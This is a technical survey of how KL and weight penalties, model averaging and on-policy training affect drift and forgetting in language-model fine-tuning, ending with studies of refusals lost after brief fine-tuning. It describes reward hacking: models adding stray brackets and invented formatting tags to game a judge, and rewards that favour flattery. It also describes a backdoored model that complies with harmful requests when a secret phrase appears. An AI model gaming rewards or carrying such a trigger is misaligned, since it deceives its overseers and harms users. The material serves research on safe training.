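*CARE-RFT* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that reverse KL penalizes unlikely answers too heavily. The penalty grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero, so it can overwhelm the reward and keep the model from learning new ways to reason. In the paper's experiments, training with the penalty preserved factual accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) but improved math scores less than training without it. However, the penalty grows only logarithmically. At β = 0.1, the penalty for making an answer certain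 is about 1.4 points of reward if its reference probability is one in a million, and 2.8 points if it is one in a trillion.

The KL penalty is also summed over tokens, so changing a few tokens adds less to it than changing many. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses this to explain a failure in a kind of training that has no answer key and rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. The model can earn high rewards by making its final answers identical. This adds to the penalty only on the few tokens that state the answer, because the reasoning before them can stay the same.

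*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the optimal distribution p* depends on the reference model p₀ however long training runs. If two answers have equal rewards, their relative probabilities are the same under p* as under p₀, so on a prompt where all answers score equally, p* equals p₀. Without the KL penalty, any distribution over the top-scoring answers is optimal, so the objective does not favor the old behavior when answers have equal rewards.

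### How DPO builds in the penalty

DPO starts from the same solution but skips the separate reward model. The formula for r(y) above expresses the reward through the optimal model's own probabilities. Substituting it into the Bradley–Terry model cancels β ln Z, because both answers belong to the same prompt. This leaves a loss that a developer can compute from a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋:

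loss = −ln σ(β ln [p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)] − β ln [p(y₋)/p₀(y₋)])

Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. If 90% of annotators prefer the first of two answers, the loss is lowest when β times the shift in log-odds between them equals ln 9, or about 2.2. The ratio of their probabilities should therefore grow 81-fold at β = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion-fold at β = 0.1.

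When each pair in a dataset has only one label, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between its two responses widens, whatever β is. How close the model stays to its reference then depends largely on the learning rate and the length of training. This fits Lambert's history of DPO, in which the method caught on only after a delay, while researchers found suitable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates.

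The loss also depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one a hundred times less likely, the loss falls, and the lost probability goes to answers outside the dataset. Some developers therefore add a term that rewards a high absolute probability for the preferred answer. RLHF, by contrast, measures divergence on answers the current model writes, so it can detect a shift toward an answer no annotator has seen.

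### When L2-SP and KL agree

For a small weight change d, the two penalties are

L2-SP: (α/2) dᵀd

KL: (β/2) dᵀFd

For small changes in the weights, a KL penalty of strength β is approximately equal to an L2-SP penalty of strength α = βc if the Fisher information matrix F is a multiple of the identity, F = cI. This condition roughly holds when the model's outputs are about equally sensitive to weight changes in every direction.

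Suppose that increasing either weight in the earlier two-weight model, with F = diag(100, 0.01), raises the expected reward at a rate of 0.1. The best step is (0.01, 0.01) with an L2-SP penalty of strength 10, and (0.0001, 1) with a KL penalty of the same strength. Both steps change the outputs by 0.005 nats, but the second gains 50 times as much reward and moves the weights about 70 times as far. The KL penalty allows a large change in the second weight because that weight barely affects the outputs, whereas L2-SP penalizes movement equally in every direction.

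The high leverage Shiromani measured in DPO updates shows that large language models are much closer to this lopsided example than to the case where F is a multiple of the identity. No single value of α can match a KL penalty across directions that differ so much.

The penalties differ more for large weight changes. In the earlier example of a model that refuses a prompt with probability 99%, moving one weight by 9.2 reduced that probability to 1%. Moving it by 13.8 reduces it to 0.01%. This more than doubles the L2-SP penalty but raises the KL divergence only from 4.50 to 4.60 nats. Once training has mostly removed a behavior, removing the rest adds little to the KL penalty.

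The KL penalty in RLHF covers only the training prompts. A weight change that barely affects the model's outputs on those prompts may still substantially affect them on a task such as translation. L2-SP penalizes distance from the starting weights, so it restrains such changes too. Which penalty better preserves the model's existing abilities is therefore partly an empirical question, as is how well drift on the training prompts predicts forgetting on other tasks.

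### An early comparison on language models

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared weight penalties, output penalties and several other restraints. The "alignment tax" is the loss of existing skills during preference tuning. The experiment is dated, since its main model, OpenLLaMA-3B, was small even then and training methods have changed, but it put many of these restraints through the same tests.

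The team first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on chat transcripts and used the resulting instruction-tuned checkpoint as the reference model. They then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness, mostly by rejection sampling. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the best answer to each prompt. They tested common-sense and general question answering (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), and French-to-English translation. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

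| Restraint | What it limits | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Sum of absolute weight changes | Strength 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | Weight distance | Strength 0.01 to 0.1 |
| LoRA | Rank of the weight change | Rank 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Squared difference between the models' outputs | Strength 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| KL reward penalty | Reverse KL from the reference | β of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
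| Early stopping | Number of training rounds | 2, 4, 6 or 8 of 10 |
| Model averaging | Fraction of the weight change kept | 0 to 1 |

To test most of the restraints, the team ran rejection sampling until the reward levelled off, then fine-tuned the reference model on the best answers with each restraint in place. They tested the KL reward penalty separately, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the experiment does not compare L2 and KL penalties on equal terms.

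Every restraint reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Lin and colleagues plotted this tradeoff for each and found that model averaging beat nearly all the others across its settings. In the PPO comparison, larger KL penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging was much more effective. LoRA had trouble learning the new behavior when applied only to the feed-forward layers, where only rank 512 gave a reasonable reward. When they also applied it to the attention layers, rank 16 was enough.

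The team also tried mixing pretraining text back into training, up to four times the amount of preference data. Mixing beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that even that much text is too small a part of the pretraining data to represent every skill.

### Why averaging did best

Model averaging needs no penalty during training. The team trained the model freely to weights θ and then moved it back along a straight line toward the reference weights:

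θ_avg = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

Here α is the fraction of the update that remains, not the strength of a penalty. The averaged model's weight distance is α times that of the fully trained model, so averaging, the winning method, keeps the weights closer to the reference. Unlike an L2 penalty, it shrinks every part of the update by the same factor. By the quadratic formula for L2-SP, a penalty that leaves 99% of the movement in a steep direction of the new loss can leave only 1% in a flat one, whereas averaging with α = 0.5 leaves half of both. If the old skills are sensitive to movement in the steep directions, averaging protects them more than the penalty does.

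Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the features that the two models use. In their simplified model, each network relies on n weak features, n₀ of which both networks share, and each feature fails with probability p. Features that fail independently are more reliable in combination. When the two tasks have the same set of labels, accuracy before averaging is an increasing function of (1 − p)√n. After averaging, it is the same function of

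√2 (1 − p)n / √(n + n₀)

If the networks share all their features, n₀ = n and the two expressions are equal. If they share none, averaging multiplies the expression by √2, an increase of about 41%. If the tasks have no labels in common, the extra features do not help.

The team argued that different language tasks have more in common in a network's lower layers, which represent words, so averaging those layers should help most. They divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the lowest group improved both the reward and the old skills, and the same pattern appeared with DPO and PPO. These results support their account, but the theory covers a one-layer classifier and does not prove that feature diversity is the cause in a transformer.

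They then gave each group of layers its own averaging fraction, choosing the fractions that made the tuned model's high-reward answers most likely. They applied the method, with a mean fraction of 0.2, to two released 7-billion-parameter chat models, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The win rates in the table come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judged the answers.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
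|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

All eight scores rose, mostly by small amounts. Averaging was also more practical, because the team could try many fractions on a finished model, while each penalty setting required a new training run. When the KL penalty β was below 0.05, PPO tended to collapse, and the model suddenly began refusing to answer or writing incomplete sentences.

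The experiment is evidence that penalizing outputs is not always better than working directly with weights. It is weaker evidence about dispositions such as refusal, because the tests measured skills and the reference model came before the harmlessness training. Moving the tuned model back toward that reference would also undo part of what it had learned about harmful requests.

### When the reward is wrong

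Reward models make mistakes, and the KL penalty is usually justified as a way to keep the fine-tuned model's answers similar to those the reward model learned to judge. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that the penalty limits the damage from a wrong reward but doesn't correct the reward. They point to a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who trained models against one reward model and scored them with a stronger one that stood in for human judgment. As the models moved away from their starting point, the training reward kept rising, while the stronger reward model's score rose and then fell.

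The formula for p* supports the objection. For every β, the ratio p*(y)/p₀(y) is larger for answers with higher rewards. If a reward model ranks flattery above accuracy, a larger β reduces the shift toward flattery but doesn't eliminate it. A larger β also reduces the improvements from the correct parts of the reward.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead change the reward to allow for its errors. Their method assumes that the rewards for a prompt could be off by some total amount. It then looks for the model with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the gap between its reward and the best model's under the same errors. In practice this adds a bonus for answers that score well but that the model rarely gives. The method's peak score on a held-out reward model was 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several answers to the same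 prompt. This improvement is still measured by another reward model.

The damage that a KL penalty limits can be serious, however. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trained a model to describe objects so that a listener could pick them out. Without a KL penalty, the model's validation reward was higher late in training, but its descriptions shrank to one or two tokens on average and its overall performance got worse. The researchers kept the penalty, with a β of only 0.02.

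### Dropping the penalty

In late 2026, Lambert still describes a KL penalty toward a reference model as the most popular form of regularization in RLHF. Several recipes for reasoning models dropped it, including Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero, Skywork OR-1 and RAGEN. These recipes train largely on problems with checkable answers. Lambert says they dropped the penalty because rewards from such problems are less prone to over-optimization, and because the runs became long enough for the penalty to hinder exploration. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-4.5 and Olmo also dropped the penalty, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

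Their experiments show why the choice depends on the reward. The table gives win rates in the first two rows and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, in the rest. All the models are from the Qwen2.5 family. The last column gives results for an alternative that penalizes the size of the training gradient.

| Source of reward | Model size | Before (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient penalty (%) |
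|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Rule that checks the answer | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule that checks the answer | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The KL penalty helped in every case where a model supplied the reward. Without it, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% when trained with the language-model judge. In these runs, models learned to get undeserved high scores from the judge by adding stray brackets and invented formatting tags. When a rule checked the answers, the penalty made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by almost eight points. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty's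 strength, β, for the math tests, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less.

The gradient penalty did best in all six cases, even though it doesn't limit distance from the reference model. It is based on the idea that reward hacking often relies on sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the answer produces a large change in score. Penalizing the gradient steers training toward flatter regions, where the reward tends to be more accurate. This result weakens the case for staying close to a reference model when a developer only wants better performance on the new task, but the tests did not measure whether the model kept its other behavior.

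Dropping the KL term does not necessarily change the weights much. Reinforcement learning barely changed Olmo-3's weights in Shiromani's measurements, so a weight penalty would have had little change to limit.

### Resetting the reference model

Other developers keep the penalty but replace the reference model with the current model at intervals. If training reaches the optimum between resets, the first round gives p₁ ∝ p₀ exp(r/β). The second uses p₁ as its reference and gives

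p₂ ∝ p₁ exp(r/β) ∝ p₀ exp(2r/β)

After i rounds the exponent is ir/β, so the optimum is the same as with a single penalty of strength β/i toward the original reference. At β = 1, the answer that started at 1% with a reward advantage of 1 rises to 2.7% after one round, 60% after five, and 99.6% after ten. The total change has no fixed limit, even though the change in each round looks small.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summarizing Reddit posts, with a stronger reward model as the judge. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for the one with 2.8 billion. For Qwen2.5, the win rate rose from 54.1% to 70.2% with 0.5 billion parameters but fell from 82.5% to 82.0% with 1.5 billion. On a broader set of instructions, resets were slightly better than a fixed reference for one model size and worse for two.

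Lowering β worked less well than using resets, even with settings that should reach the same optimum. The researchers compared a fixed β of 0.06 with five rounds of resets at 0.3. The two models had similar training rewards, but the judge scored the one trained with resets much higher. Reducing β on a matching schedule closed only part of the gap. The researchers attribute the difference to the path of training, saying that the gradient shrinks late in each round and the model settles in a flatter region where its reward model is more accurate.

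Resets gave DPO little or no benefit in the same tests. Lee, Han and colleagues argue that resetting on a fixed schedule can also allow more divergence than the improvement requires. Their method keeps the original reference and adjusts β for each preference pair. It estimates how the gap between the two answers would change under a slightly higher or lower β, and lowers β if doing so would separate them more clearly. The method outperformed DPO with resets on standard chatbot benchmarks.

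Resetting the reference model is riskier when the original reference is a safety-trained checkpoint whose refusals the developer wants to keep. After the first reset, the penalty pulls the model toward a recent copy of itself. If that copy refuses slightly less often than the original, the penalty tends to preserve the lower refusal rate.

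## What predicts forgetting after reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Models trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty often forget less than models trained by SFT, even though nothing in their training objective holds them near the reference model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this difference and compared changes in weights, internal activations and outputs to find what best predicts it.

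The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained separately on math problems, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, trained to pick up a can in simulation. For the language models, reinforcement learning (RL) used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used the same prompts with example answers, which came from DeepSeek R1 for math and GPT-4o for chemistry. Six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and coding measured what the language models forgot. The test of forgetting for the robot model was opening and closing drawers, a skill it had before this training.

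A method can appear to forget little because it has learned little, so the team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs each method achieved between new and old skills. At equal accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all of their old performance, unlike the SFT models. The gap was widest in math, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, had the same tradeoff when trained on chemistry with SFT.

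### Predictors in a toy task

Finding what predicts forgetting takes hundreds of training runs, so Shenfeld and colleagues studied a small version of the problem. They pretrained a three-layer network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For digits, any answer with the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many different output distributions were therefore equally accurate, as in most language tasks.

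They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and tested it on clothing. One SFT dataset labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. RL rewarded any answer with the right parity. Each method produced about 500 networks, counting checkpoints saved during training. For each candidate predictor, the table shows the share of the variance in forgetting that a quadratic curve explained (R²).

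| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

Forgetting followed a single curve across the RL runs and both kinds of SFT run when plotted against forward KL. The Fisher-weighted measure of weight change is close to what EWC penalizes, and the team estimated its Fisher values on images from the old task. Forward KL predicted forgetting much better than this measure, even though it used only images from the new task. But measuring outputs was not enough by itself, since the L2 distance between output distributions predicted forgetting no better than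 the Fisher-weighted or spectral measure of weight change.

The table leaves out plain L2 weight distance, so it does not directly test the quantity that L2-SP penalizes. The toy task may also make KL look like a better predictor of forgetting than it generally is. Digits and clothing share the same ten outputs, so training the network to answer 0 or 1 for every digit could easily push it toward those answers for clothing too.

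### Why on-policy training finds nearby solutions

GRPO is on-policy: it trains on answers the current model writes, while SFT uses fixed answers from elsewhere. GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, which are not part of SFT's training data. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with two more methods. One was a simplified RL algorithm that reinforces correct answers and skips wrong ones. The other, SimPO, uses fixed pairs of right and wrong answers. The simplified algorithm behaved like GRPO, and SimPO behaved like SFT. On-policy sampling therefore accounted for the smaller KL divergence and the better retention.

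A short lemma shows why. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, and only A and B are correct. Sampling from the model and discarding wrong answers yields A 75% of the time and B 25%. The reverse KL of this new distribution from the original model is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. A dataset in which the answer is always B is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats.

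More generally, let p be the model's distribution and S the set of correct answers. For any distribution q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q, p) = KL(q, p restricted to S) − ln p(S)

The last term does not depend on q, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p restricted to S and rescaled. Rejection sampling therefore produces the always-correct distribution closest to the model in reverse KL.

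Shenfeld and colleagues show that policy-gradient RL with a 0-or-1 reward amounts to repeating two steps:

qₜ = the always-correct distribution that minimizes KL(q, pₜ)

pₜ₊₁ = the distribution the model can represent that minimizes KL(qₜ, p)

They prove that this process converges to the always-correct model closest in reverse KL to the starting one. The proof assumes a finite set of answers and an exponential-family model, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. The model must also give every answer some probability and be able to represent a perfect solution, and any errors in the second step must add up to a finite total. A model that gives every answer some probability can approach perfect accuracy but never reach it, so the theorem describes a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks are not generally exponential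 families. The theorem therefore explains why RL tends toward nearby solutions, but does not guarantee that RL on a language model finds the nearest one.

If closeness in KL is what prevents forgetting, SFT with the right labels should do as well as RL. In the toy task, the team could calculate the always-correct label distribution closest to the pretrained network's outputs. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than RL at the same accuracy, and SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the distribution a model ends up with than on the algorithm that produced it.

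SFT can still cause substantial forgetting when its target distribution is close to the initial model. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number. In one condition, they sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model and used the correct ones for SFT. According to the lemma, those answers come from the closest always-correct distribution. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost an average of 34.6 points on other tests, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Its forward KL was 39.3, against 4.1 for GRPO, so it had moved far from its reference. One likely reason is that a few samples per prompt represent the distribution poorly, and repeated training on them makes the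 model too confident in those answers. SFT caused much less forgetting when the team generated new answers at the start of each epoch.

Chen and colleagues also ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty. Retention was similar either way, except in Llama models trained on instruction following, so the penalty does not explain most of RL's advantage.

### Sparse updates and bfloat16

Another proposed explanation was that RL changes only a small part of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL altered 5% to 30% of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this sparsity came from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the sparsity disappeared and performance was identical.

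Bfloat16 keeps so few digits that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is rounded away. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a single step at a typical RL learning rate changes the weight by about 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, confirmed this mechanism in five models, where about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value afterward. Training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes accumulate until some are large enough to change the bfloat16 value.

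Over a whole training run, RL does leave more weights unchanged in bfloat16 than SFT. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT in most cases. This is mostly because RL's steps are small, which agrees with the tiny weight changes that Shiromani measured. It is not evidence that RL updates only a small subnetwork.

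### How well KL predicts forgetting in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL explained 71% of the variance in forgetting in their language models. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting across two small models, three training methods and three tasks. That correlation means a straight line explains 27% of the variance (0.52 squared), which is not directly comparable to the 71% because that figure comes from a quadratic curve.

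Much of the weakness in the correlation between KL and forgetting comes from pooling different tasks. Within each task, Chen and colleagues' published figures give correlations of 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though with only six models per task. KL was far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks. A Qwen model trained on Countdown with GRPO had a KL of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points on other tasks, while the same model trained on its own MMLU answers had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. A developer therefore can't expect one KL limit to allow the same amount of forgetting for every training task.

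Even within a task, most of the correlation comes from the gap between GRPO and SFT. Chen and colleagues compared SFT on the model's own answers with SFT on a larger model's answers in six pairs of runs. In four pairs, the model with the larger KL forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset for both models tested, but the correlation was often negative on a set of biomedical questions. Each of these correlations is based on only six runs.

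Theory gives a reason to expect such exceptions. *TMS* (2026) proves that the average score on a set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most the average of √(2 KL) on those prompts. If the KL is 0.02 nats on every old-task prompt, the score can fall by no more than 0.2. KL on new-task prompts gives no such guarantee. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting KL on new prompts prevents forgetting only when those prompts are similar enough to the old ones. Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic account of why divergence on a new task should disrupt old skills.

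### When SFT retains and RL forgets

The most serious challenge to the claim that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning is that the SFT runs may have been too aggressive. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, then lowered the SFT learning rate by a factor of five to ten and used smaller batches. Each cell shows the change in points on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tests. IFEval tests instruction following.

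| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Gentler training removed most of the forgetting in all four cases, and in the first case the model also learned the new task better. The 1-billion-parameter model still forgot less with GRPO. The criticism applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, which compared many learning rates and batch sizes. But on the same kind of chemistry questions, Joshi and colleagues found an SFT setting that raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 34.6 points and lowered its scores on older tests by only 1.4 points. When they used bar-exam questions,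 SFT lowered the older scores by 9.9 points. An on-policy method, which trains the model on its own answers guided by a copy that sees the correct answer, lowered them by 5.4 points and taught the model more.

These results weaken the case for on-policy training more than the case for KL, because smaller steps probably also change the outputs less. They weaken the case for weight distance even more. Joshi and colleagues tracked L1, L2 and maximum weight change during training, hoping to find a warning sign of forgetting that requires no tests of old skills. None of the three measures noticeably distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others.

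Forgetting also depends on the source of the example answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used SFT to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on answers from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot far more broadly than the Qwen model, which outscored the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions outside its training data.

During on-policy RL, a model can also lose skills it learned earlier in the same run. With GRPO, a prompt gives no training signal when all the sampled answers earn the same reward, so the mix of prompts that affect the model keeps changing. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect by saving the successful answers from GRPO runs and using them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on coding ended an average of 12.4 points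 below its earlier peak success rate on each problem when the answers were in their original order, compared with 4.3 points when they were shuffled. Mixing earlier successful answers back into training reduced these losses in both SFT and RL.

### Changes in internal structure

SFT may also reorganize a network's internal computations more than RL does. Shenfeld and colleagues compared each model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after fine-tuning, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the representations have the same structure. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model scored 0.56.

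Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct uses to answer science questions. In the runs that learned the task best, the RL model still used 72.5% of the original heads and the SFT model 59.0%. These figures should be compared with a baseline of about 50%, because each circuit contained about half of the model's heads and a random set of that size would include about half of the original ones. The RL model also kept more of its old skills despite a larger KL divergence, which seems to contradict *RL's Razor*. However, the team measured KL on the old tasks and started RL from the SFT model, so they did not test the same prediction.

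Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, claim that SFT tends to rewrite the internal structure behind a behavior, while reward-based training mostly changes how the model uses that structure. They studied repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) in Llama-3.1-8B. For each behavior, they found the feed-forward units that best predicted it and the few directions that captured most of the variation in those units' activity. They trained models to show more or less of each behavior and compared these directions before and after training. The average overlap was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO, where 1 means no change. Running DPO after SFT did not restore the original directions.

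The reward-based method here was DPO, which learns from fixed answers, so this evidence does not support the on-policy explanation. DPO also changed the behaviors less. On one measure of sycophancy, the SFT models trained to be more and less sycophantic ended at 0.886 and 0.442, while the corresponding DPO models ended at 0.370 and 0.342. DPO may have preserved the internal structure only because it changed the behavior so little.

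### Capability tests and safety behavior

The retention tests in *RL's Razor* cover skills such as coding and common sense but not refusal of harmful requests, so its finding that KL predicts forgetting may not extend to safety behavior. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks, but averaged those scores with scores on math and other skills before correlating the average with KL.

Joshi and colleagues used the same two benchmarks and reported separate scores for Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the model scored 21.5% on WildJailbreak, which tests resistance to prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and 77.2% on WildGuardTest, which tests refusal of harmful requests. After SFT on chemistry, the scores were 18.0% and 75.1%. The on-policy method lowered them more, to 13.4% and 73.0%. SFT on bar-exam questions lowered them the most, to 10.7% and 65.2%, but it lowered the model's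 MMLU score by only 0.2 points.

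## The loss of refusals after brief fine-tuning

Well before Joshi and colleagues' experiments, researchers knew that refusals are unusually easy to lose. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) briefly fine-tuned two chat models already trained to refuse harmful requests, then measured how often the models gave harmful answers.

The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. The test had 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and none appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

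| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before (%) | After (%) | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 examples that stress obedience | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 68.2 |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0 | 18.8 |

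The obedience examples contained nothing harmful. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct is a collection of conversations about images. The starting rates vary partly because each dataset had its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on ten harmful examples for only five gradient steps. They did not measure how far the weights moved, but their optimizer changes each weight by roughly the learning rate or less per step, which implies a total change of around 1% of a typical weight's size. In the models Wang measured, instruction tuning changed the weights by 0.6% to 16%.

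Ordinary tests can also miss the loss of refusals. The team trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply only when a request contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the plain test instructions and 63.3% with the phrase added. A function distance measured on the plain instructions would have missed most of this change.

### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 are now several generations old. Cao, Lyu and colleagues repeated the harmless-data test on eight open chat models, the newest from 2025, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026). They trained all eight with LoRA on three datasets of general instructions (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) and two of narrow tasks (GSM8K math problems and MedQA medical questions). They also trained two of the models with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.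 Three runs per combination gave 138 fine-tuned models.

The table shows the percentage of 288 harmful requests that each model complied with, according to a language-model judge. The ranges cover all runs of each type.

| Model | Before | After instruction data | After task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 | 0.3–1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 | 21.9–28.1 |
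| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 9.7–23.6 | 1.7–5.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 6.9–47.6 | 0.3–35.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 10.1–35.8 | 0.7–1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 | 0.3–2.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.7 | 53.5–84.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | 3.1 | 40.6–70.8 | not tested |

Fine-tuning on instruction data weakened refusals in every model. Fine-tuning on task data mostly did not, except in OLMo-2-13B, which complied with 24% to 36% of harmful requests after training on math problems. Results also varied by chance, with runs that differed only in their random seed finishing as much as 26 points apart.

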